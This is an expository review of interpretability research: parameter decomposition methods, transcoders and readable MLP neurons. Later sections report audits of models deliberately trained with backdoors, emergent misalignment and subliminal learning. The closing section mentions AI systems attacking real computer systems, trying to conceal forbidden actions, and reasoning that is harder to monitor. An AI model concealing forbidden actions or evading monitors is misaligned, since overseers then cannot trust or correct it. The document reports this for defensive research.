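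This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something GPT-2 uses. But we can't learn much about splitting from it, because two sentences aren't enough to tell whether the "Woods" subcomponent is part of a rule for all golfers or is specific to one name.

### The splitting test on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a language model trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had an average causal importance above one in a million. An average of 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each token.

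To test for splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, a stricter definition than the one that gives the count of 10,000. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

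The researchers tested whether the extra live latents in the larger transcoders were new features or came from broad latents splitting. They compared the directions that latents write in dictionaries of different sizes, and counted two latents as matching if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents matched more than one latent in the larger one, as we would expect if broad latents had split. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results.

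The flat count is better evidence for VPD than the low rate of multiple matches, which we would see without splitting but also if two runs found different subcomponents. That seems to be part of the explanation, because VPD runs that differ only in their random seed do not agree closely. When the researchers paired each subcomponent with its most similar counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors that subcomponents write, 0.52 for those they read, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Among transcoders trained in the usual way, the per-layer version scored 0.81 and the cross-layer version 0.61.

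VPD thus finds a similar number of parts with different seeds, but not the same parts. Some disagreement is harmless, since any two perpendicular directions in a plane describe a rotation equally well. Grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove that kind of disagreement, but it raised the similarity between seeds only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the grouping carefully. They also suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case a good method need not find the same one with every seed.

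The flat count shows that VPD leaves spare capacity unused, since even the smallest run had room for 19,456 subcomponents, almost three times as many as it used. It doesn't show what happens to general mechanisms when capacity is scarce. A count also can't detect absorption, because a decomposition with one subcomponent for labradors and one for all other dogs has the same number of parts as one with a subcomponent for labradors and one for all dogs.

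Some evidence suggests that VPD preserves general mechanisms. In the second layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent direct attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. VPD did not split this behaviour into separate subcomponents for different contexts, although the frequency loss rewards such splitting.

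Another case in the same layer is harder to interpret. One key subcomponent responds to words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it", and a second responds only to "it". Both interact with the same query subcomponent, and their roles largely overlap. They might be a general rule and a special case that VPD has separated, or two fragments of one rule. Removing each key subcomponent on "it" and on "there" would help show which.

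### How much of the model the subcomponents reproduce

A decomposition could avoid splitting by describing the model badly, so the count means little without a measure of accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different masks, always leaving out the remainder Δ. They converted each resulting loss into pretraining compute recovered, the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

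| Subcomponents kept | Next-token loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

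The measure magnifies small differences near the end of training, when the loss falls slowly. Still, the roughly 205 subcomponents that the method marks as important at each token do not reproduce the full model. Adding random amounts of the other subcomponents brings the loss closer to the full model's, so as a group they contribute something.

The researchers compare these figures with the 10% that OpenAI reported when it replaced one layer of GPT-4 with its SAE of 16 million latents. VPD recovered 8% to 27% even with every layer replaced. The comparison is rough because the two models differ enormously in size and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

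Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows with the number of optimiser steps used to find them. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though it keeps every subcomponent marked as fully important.

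Harmless noise on single inputs can explain only part of this result, because the optimiser had to make the same choices for all 128 texts in the batch. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but think much greater robustness is possible.

These failures do not mean that the subcomponents have split, because splitting a copying step into eight directions would also fail under random masks, and this decomposition holds up fairly well under those. But the failures weaken the claim that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Someone who merges many such explanations, or removes a large set of subcomponents to erase a topic, cannot be sure of avoiding harmful combinations.

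Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by altering the output vector of one subcomponent. A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned the same model through selected subcomponents. Performance improved when the author switched to training only the subcomponent whose description mentioned German and nothing else. These are single cases, but they suggest that the descriptions can guide changes to the weights.

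### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLPs at once, with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders, and measured the increase in next-token loss. VPD gave a smaller increase at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's output, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of part from the effect of the training objective.

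When the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. The result then depended on whether each transcoder received the original activation or one that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
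|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders did at least as well as VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but far worse under the others. Transcoders that faithfully copied each MLP would have done well under both, but these had learned either to compensate for one another's errors or to depend on there being none. VPD can adapt in this way less easily because its subcomponents are pieces of the original weights and its random masks expose it to many kinds of partial removal during training. Stability is therefore a better argument for VPD than accuracy, since a transcoder can be more accurate at the same sparsity.

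The researchers compared interpretability using an intruder test. A language model is given several passages and has to pick the one on which a subcomponent is not active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. The VPD result depends on ignoring causal importances below 0.1, because including them made the subcomponents look much less coherent. The table of masks supports ignoring them, since removing these weak activations barely changes the loss.

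### The cost of decomposing a model

In May 2026, VPD's developers wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. Their own experiment shows why this would take a lot of compute. VPD trained for 400,000 steps, each with 64 passages of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens in total. The transcoders trained on 500 million tokens, and the language model itself on about 52 billion.

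The token count understates the difference, because the network that predicts causal importance is about six times the size of the language model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the predictor alone took about 1.5 times as much compute as training the language model. Every step also needed extra runs of the model to update the adversarial masks.

The method also needs careful tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues say a new model usually requires a new weight for the importance loss and new learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary. Deeper models may need more adversarial steps. A smaller predictor might improve the compute ratio, but they have not shown how small it can be.

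Vigouroux and Sharkey's July 2026 method could reduce this work by covering only chosen inputs. It suits a narrow question about a large model, such as how the model completes one kind of sentence, but it does not give a full list of the model's mechanisms.

Other work has kept the small model and studied the step after decomposition, which groups subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, left the decomposition method unchanged and compared ways of grouping. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on output gradients would best recover the known mechanisms of toy models. Grouping subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs worked better, and remained the preferred choice on the 67-million-parameter model.

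### Decomposing matrices in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested VPD on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features* and proposed a different method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They argue that a matrix deep inside a large model gets too weak a training signal from the final output, so ASPD trains on the matrix's own output.

ASPD also joins each part of the matrix to a latent. An encoder reads the residual stream and selects a few latents with the BatchTopK rule. Each latent has a direction in a decoder that rebuilds the residual stream, as in an SAE. It also has a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which is on whenever the latent is active. For an input x, the method approximates the matrix's output as

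Wx ≈ the sum of (v · x)u over the active latents

Training minimises the error in this output plus the error in rebuilding the residual stream. Each part of the weights therefore has a latent that a researcher can interpret in the usual way.

The experiments decomposed an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The table gives scores on the intruder test, where guessing would score 0.20. The matrix transcoder is a version of ASPD described below.

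| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring causal importances up to 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD's subcomponents were close to uninterpretable in both larger models. Ignoring weak activations, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, made VPD score about as well as the transcoder on GPT-2 but helped little on the larger models. Combining that filter with training on the matrix's output raised VPD's scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, still well below ASPD's.

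The setup may have put VPD at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the number used for VPD on the four-layer model. They gave VPD's importance loss the same weight in all three models, although VPD's developers say this setting usually needs adjusting. They also used an unusually high number of subcomponents, 24,576 for the GPT-2 matrix, compared with 3,072 in an earlier VPD decomposition of a matrix of the same shape. VPD's developers recommend no more than about twice the number the matrix needs.

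Cao and colleagues checked one of these settings by automatically adjusting the weight of the importance loss during training to reach the intended sparsity, but VPD's scores did not improve. A longer and better-tuned run might still succeed, but the May 2026 statement was a forecast. VPD has been shown to work on a four-layer model, and it did badly in this first comparison on larger models.

ASPD also did better than VPD when the researchers edited the weights. They trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, chose a target latent, and subtracted the parts that seemed to affect it most. On Qwen, the target's share of the total change was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random parts. For VPD it was 0.9 times as high, slightly worse than random. Even with ASPD, the target accounted for only about 5% of the total change, so the edit still affected many other latents.

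### What ASPD gives up

ASPD scales to larger models partly by dropping requirements meant to prevent splitting. Its parts do not have to add up to the original matrix, and its training does not include testing what happens when inactive parts are on. Cao and colleagues accept that the ablation losses prevent splitting by design, but they left these losses out because adding them made the matrix transcoder worse and removing them from VPD had mixed effects.

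ASPD is closely related to dictionary methods. If it no longer reconstructs the residual stream and uses the same vector to read the input and determine when a part is active, it becomes a matrix transcoder, which is a transcoder for a single matrix. Cao and colleagues therefore consider transcoders a kind of parameter decomposition, though one could equally call ASPD a transcoder with a separate gate for each latent. The more important question is whether ASPD also shares transcoders' tendency to split features.

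ASPD's loss favors this kind of splitting. A single weight matrix is a linear map, which is the easiest kind of map for a transcoder to keep dividing among narrower latents. VPD rejects the eight-way split of a matrix that copies a plane, because the inactive parts may be on. ASPD always leaves them off, so the split introduces only a 1.3% error and uses one fewer active part on each input. ASPD uses a Matryoshka loss when it reconstructs the residual stream, which should help preserve common general latents, but that loss does not apply to the matrix's output.

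The published scores cannot settle whether ASPD splits. The comparison used one dictionary size for each matrix, so it does not show whether the number of live parts would level off as capacity grows. The intruder test may favour splitting, since the odd passage out is easier to spot when the others all concern one narrow subject. Cao and colleagues also measured the overlap between the tokens that activate different parts, which on Gemma was 0.03 for ASPD and 0.44 for VPD. Low overlap shows that the parts are not copies of one another, but splitting a general mechanism into parts that activate on different tokens would also produce low overlap.

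Adding the ablation losses to the matrix transcoder lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. One possible reason is that many of its coherent parts worked only while related parts were off, as split parts would. Another is that the losses didn't suit the transcoder's design, since Cao and colleagues used only random removal and say that a proper adaptation would take considerable work. Repeating the experiment at several dictionary sizes could help distinguish these explanations.

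Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, using 6,144 parts per matrix. An average of 32 parts per matrix were active at each token, or about 2,300 across the model. VPD used 205 active parts per token across the 24 matrices of its smaller model, or about nine per matrix. The models and accuracy targets differ, but ASPD clearly uses many more parts to explain a single token.

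They used this decomposition to study how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Some detect the repeated name, and others steer attention away from it. Using ASPD, they found parts of the weights with matching roles. Removing one query part and one key part from a head of the second kind greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name, so these parts contribute to the known mechanism.

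The level of detail was uneven. In one head, the researchers found a part for "token following a name" but none for the more specific "token after John" that the task seems to require. They also found several parts that behaved alike and were only partly understood. Those could be separate mechanisms or pieces of one, an uncertainty also left unresolved for the many name-order latents in SAEs for GPT-2.

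## Reading neurons without a learned dictionary

Parameter decompositions, like dictionaries, need training and tuning before anyone can read them. In late 2026, researchers at the AI companies Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this step is often unnecessary because the neurons in a language model's MLPs are already readable. A trained network has a fixed number of neurons, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size, and general units can't disappear because someone chose a larger dictionary.

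### What a neuron reads and writes

In most current language models, an MLP neuron has two vectors that it reads with, g and u, and one that it writes, w. For an input x, its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and it adds a × w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Its output is close to zero when its input is very negative and close to the input itself when that is large, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, and researchers often treat a neuron as two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

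Neurons are plausible units because the network applies this nonlinear step to each one separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's outputs.

Older evidence is less favorable to neurons. Bricken and colleagues had a person score the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The neurons were also less consistent than SAE latents between two training runs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components did.

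### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the early studies of neurons, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that turned the field away from studying neurons. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, starts with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They took this as a sign of superposition. If so, the particular combination would be arbitrary, and the features would have to be separated before anyone could study them.

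Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to something cats and cars share. That something is a V shape, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also withdraws a second famous example, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. It seemed to show a car feature spread over unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron uses that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

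Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the network's architecture for overloading its late layers. In a network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. If small networks relied on superposition, their neurons should have combined more unrelated things instead.

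This closely resembles feature splitting, but it happens inside the network. Widening an SAE leaves the network's activations unchanged, so the finer latents may have no counterpart in the computation, whereas the narrower neurons in a larger network are part of how that network computes. The dog-and-labrador argument also does not directly carry over, because ordinary training does not penalise the number of active neurons. A larger network could still treat cars as one category if a later neuron took input from all the specific car neurons. To find out, a researcher would have to study the connections between neurons as well as the neurons.

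Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the poles have one dominant job, though many of these also have minor, related responses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

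The improvement depends partly on what counts as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call its responses unrelated. People can also find a chain between almost any two concepts after the fact. In a fair test, people would judge real pairs of responses alongside randomly matched pairs, without knowing which were which.

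### Removing 92.2% of the activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

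The result shows that most of the effect of these experts comes from strong activations, so it is reasonable to describe a neuron by its strongest responses. But the activation formula alone produces some concentration. If g · x and u · x were independent, normally distributed noise and the gate were a plain ReLU, the strongest 7.8% of neurons would account for about 80% of the total squared activation. This kind of sparsity is therefore weak evidence that each neuron represents something recognisable.

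A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it seems. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% returned the loss to its level after 27% of training. The conversion would differ for Qwen, but a small rise in loss late in training can represent a large drop in ability.

### One role or several

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons had caused each strong neuron activation and how later parts of the network used the output. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

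This is a better test than looking for a common theme in the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts on different subjects can activate it through the same circuit. But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. Weighting modes by their effect also gives little importance to rare ones. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, which hardly matters for a general description of the neuron but would matter to someone looking for everything the model uses to represent tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

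### How well the descriptions predict

AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to another language model and tested what it could do with them.

In one test, the model had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "text about Colorado" separates Colorado passages from random ones even if the neuron also responds to Utah. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000. Then only about 2% of the passages the model picked out of ordinary text would activate the neuron strongly.

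Random text is also a poor way to find gaps like those absorption causes in SAEs. If a neuron described as "dogs" never fired on labradors, the score would barely change, because few random passages mention labradors. Passages chosen to resemble the description would be a much better test for such gaps.

A second test required predicting the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by removing the neuron. In the range of strong activations, the predictions recovered 73% of the repairable damage. This test is harder than picking out passages because the predictions have to be right at individual tokens, but it may not require predicting strength very accurately. For example, if a neuron fires at strengths 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the damage is proportional to the squared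 error, predicting 2 every time it fires would recover 86% of the damage.

In the third test, the model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Choosing among existing examples could not produce this result, so the descriptions must identify something that causes the neurons to fire. But success shows only that the described property is one cause of firing, and a neuron with a second, unrelated cause could pass just as easily.

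### What neurons add to the output

A neuron may respond to many kinds of input, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector w. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic therefore interpret a neuron by what it adds as well as by what activates it.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name. The neuron has one function if we count by outputs and two if we count by inputs. This choice also affects any estimate of how many neurons have a single function.

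Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read neurons' outputs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to convert a direction at an intermediate layer into the words that direction makes more likely. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

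This low rate is consistent with the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the "John" neuron would count as adding a single concept. The rate also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values from some token positions corrupt the average, and that their improved version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. An average can also hide an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts.

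Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to follow a concept through the model, because a reader does not have to reinterpret the outputs at each layer.

Facts were still spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the explanation of a single fact is readable but long. Christensen and Smith had changed GPT-2's answers about two athletes by suppressing only three subcomponents, though in a smaller model and with a decomposition trained on just those facts.

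### Detecting harmful text and auditing models

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and its J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that SAE latents rarely improve on ordinary probes when labels are available.

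In one test, adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, and it required neither a dictionary nor labels.

Neurons have a clearer advantage for studying what further training has changed. A finetuned model has the same neurons as the original, so a researcher can compare each one with its earlier version. With two separately trained SAEs, the researcher would first have to match latents, and many have no match even when only the random seed differs. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models deliberately trained to have problems. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only with a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations, or subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated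 output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and finetuning seemed mostly to reuse functions that neurons already had.

They also examined public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like backdoors. This practical use of readable neurons doesn't require every neuron to have a single meaning.

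### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' figure for sparsity comes from one model. inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means they have no experts and use every MLP neuron on every token.

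| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

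These figures limit how far Cammarata's comparison with car neurons applies. If larger models only replaced each broad neuron with several narrower ones that never fire together, the number needed on a token would stay about the same, and the share in Gemma 3 would have fallen to about 1%. It stayed far above that, so the larger models must also use more neurons on each token, partly because they have more layers.

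A person could not use an explanation with 286,000 entries for one token, even if each entry were clear. Explaining a particular output may require far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest, but that explanation leaves out the rest of what the model is doing.

Even the Qwen model in the Goodfire study looks less sparse when inneratom-ai includes the shared expert. Under Tigges and colleagues' rule, the model keeps all of that expert's neurons, which brings the share of neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12%.

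The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only some of the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the problem may not arise there.

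### Weak activations and unfamiliar text

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to red campaign hats and to people around Trump, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata considers these weaker responses related to the neuron's main subject. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures.

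Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of a neuron are therefore most reliable at the activations where it has the most effect. But thousands of weak activations can have a large combined effect. In the largest Gemma, a dense model, inneratom-ai had to keep at least a fifth of the neurons to stay within the same loss.

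A neuron's apparent meaning also depends on the text a researcher uses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions should predict behaviour in new situations, because interpretability is meant to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. The post proposes tests on nonsense text, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Missing a neuron's rare second role would be most harmful in these cases. SAEs showed a similar dependence in Dorrell's test on French Wikipedia, where two latents formed a hierarchy that did not exist in the training text.

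Several researchers also doubt the wider conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the outlook. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

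### Curves and combinations of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, which shows why combinations matter. A list of neurons might include several that each respond to a range of counts, but, like a list of SAE latents, it would omit their order. It would also omit the rotation that compares the count with the line width, because attention heads perform that rotation and have no MLP neurons. VPD does decompose the weights of attention heads.

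Readable neurons do not rule out superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes it from the mixing of concepts in single neurons. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, but about 459,000 MLP neurons write to it. If even a tenth of them write different concepts, and their outputs keep their meaning across layers, as Shone and Dunlap report, many of the directions they write to must overlap. Cammarata's argument is therefore mainly about whether neurons combine unrelated things, and it leaves open how much superposition there is in the residual stream.

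### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had introduced feature splitting three years earlier, announced that it was moving away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks. The team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

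Several of the reasons concern what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors need to inspect activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and the team has put much more work into finding out why.

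These tasks don't require a complete list of features. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. A researcher may be able to answer such a question about one incident without decomposing the whole network.
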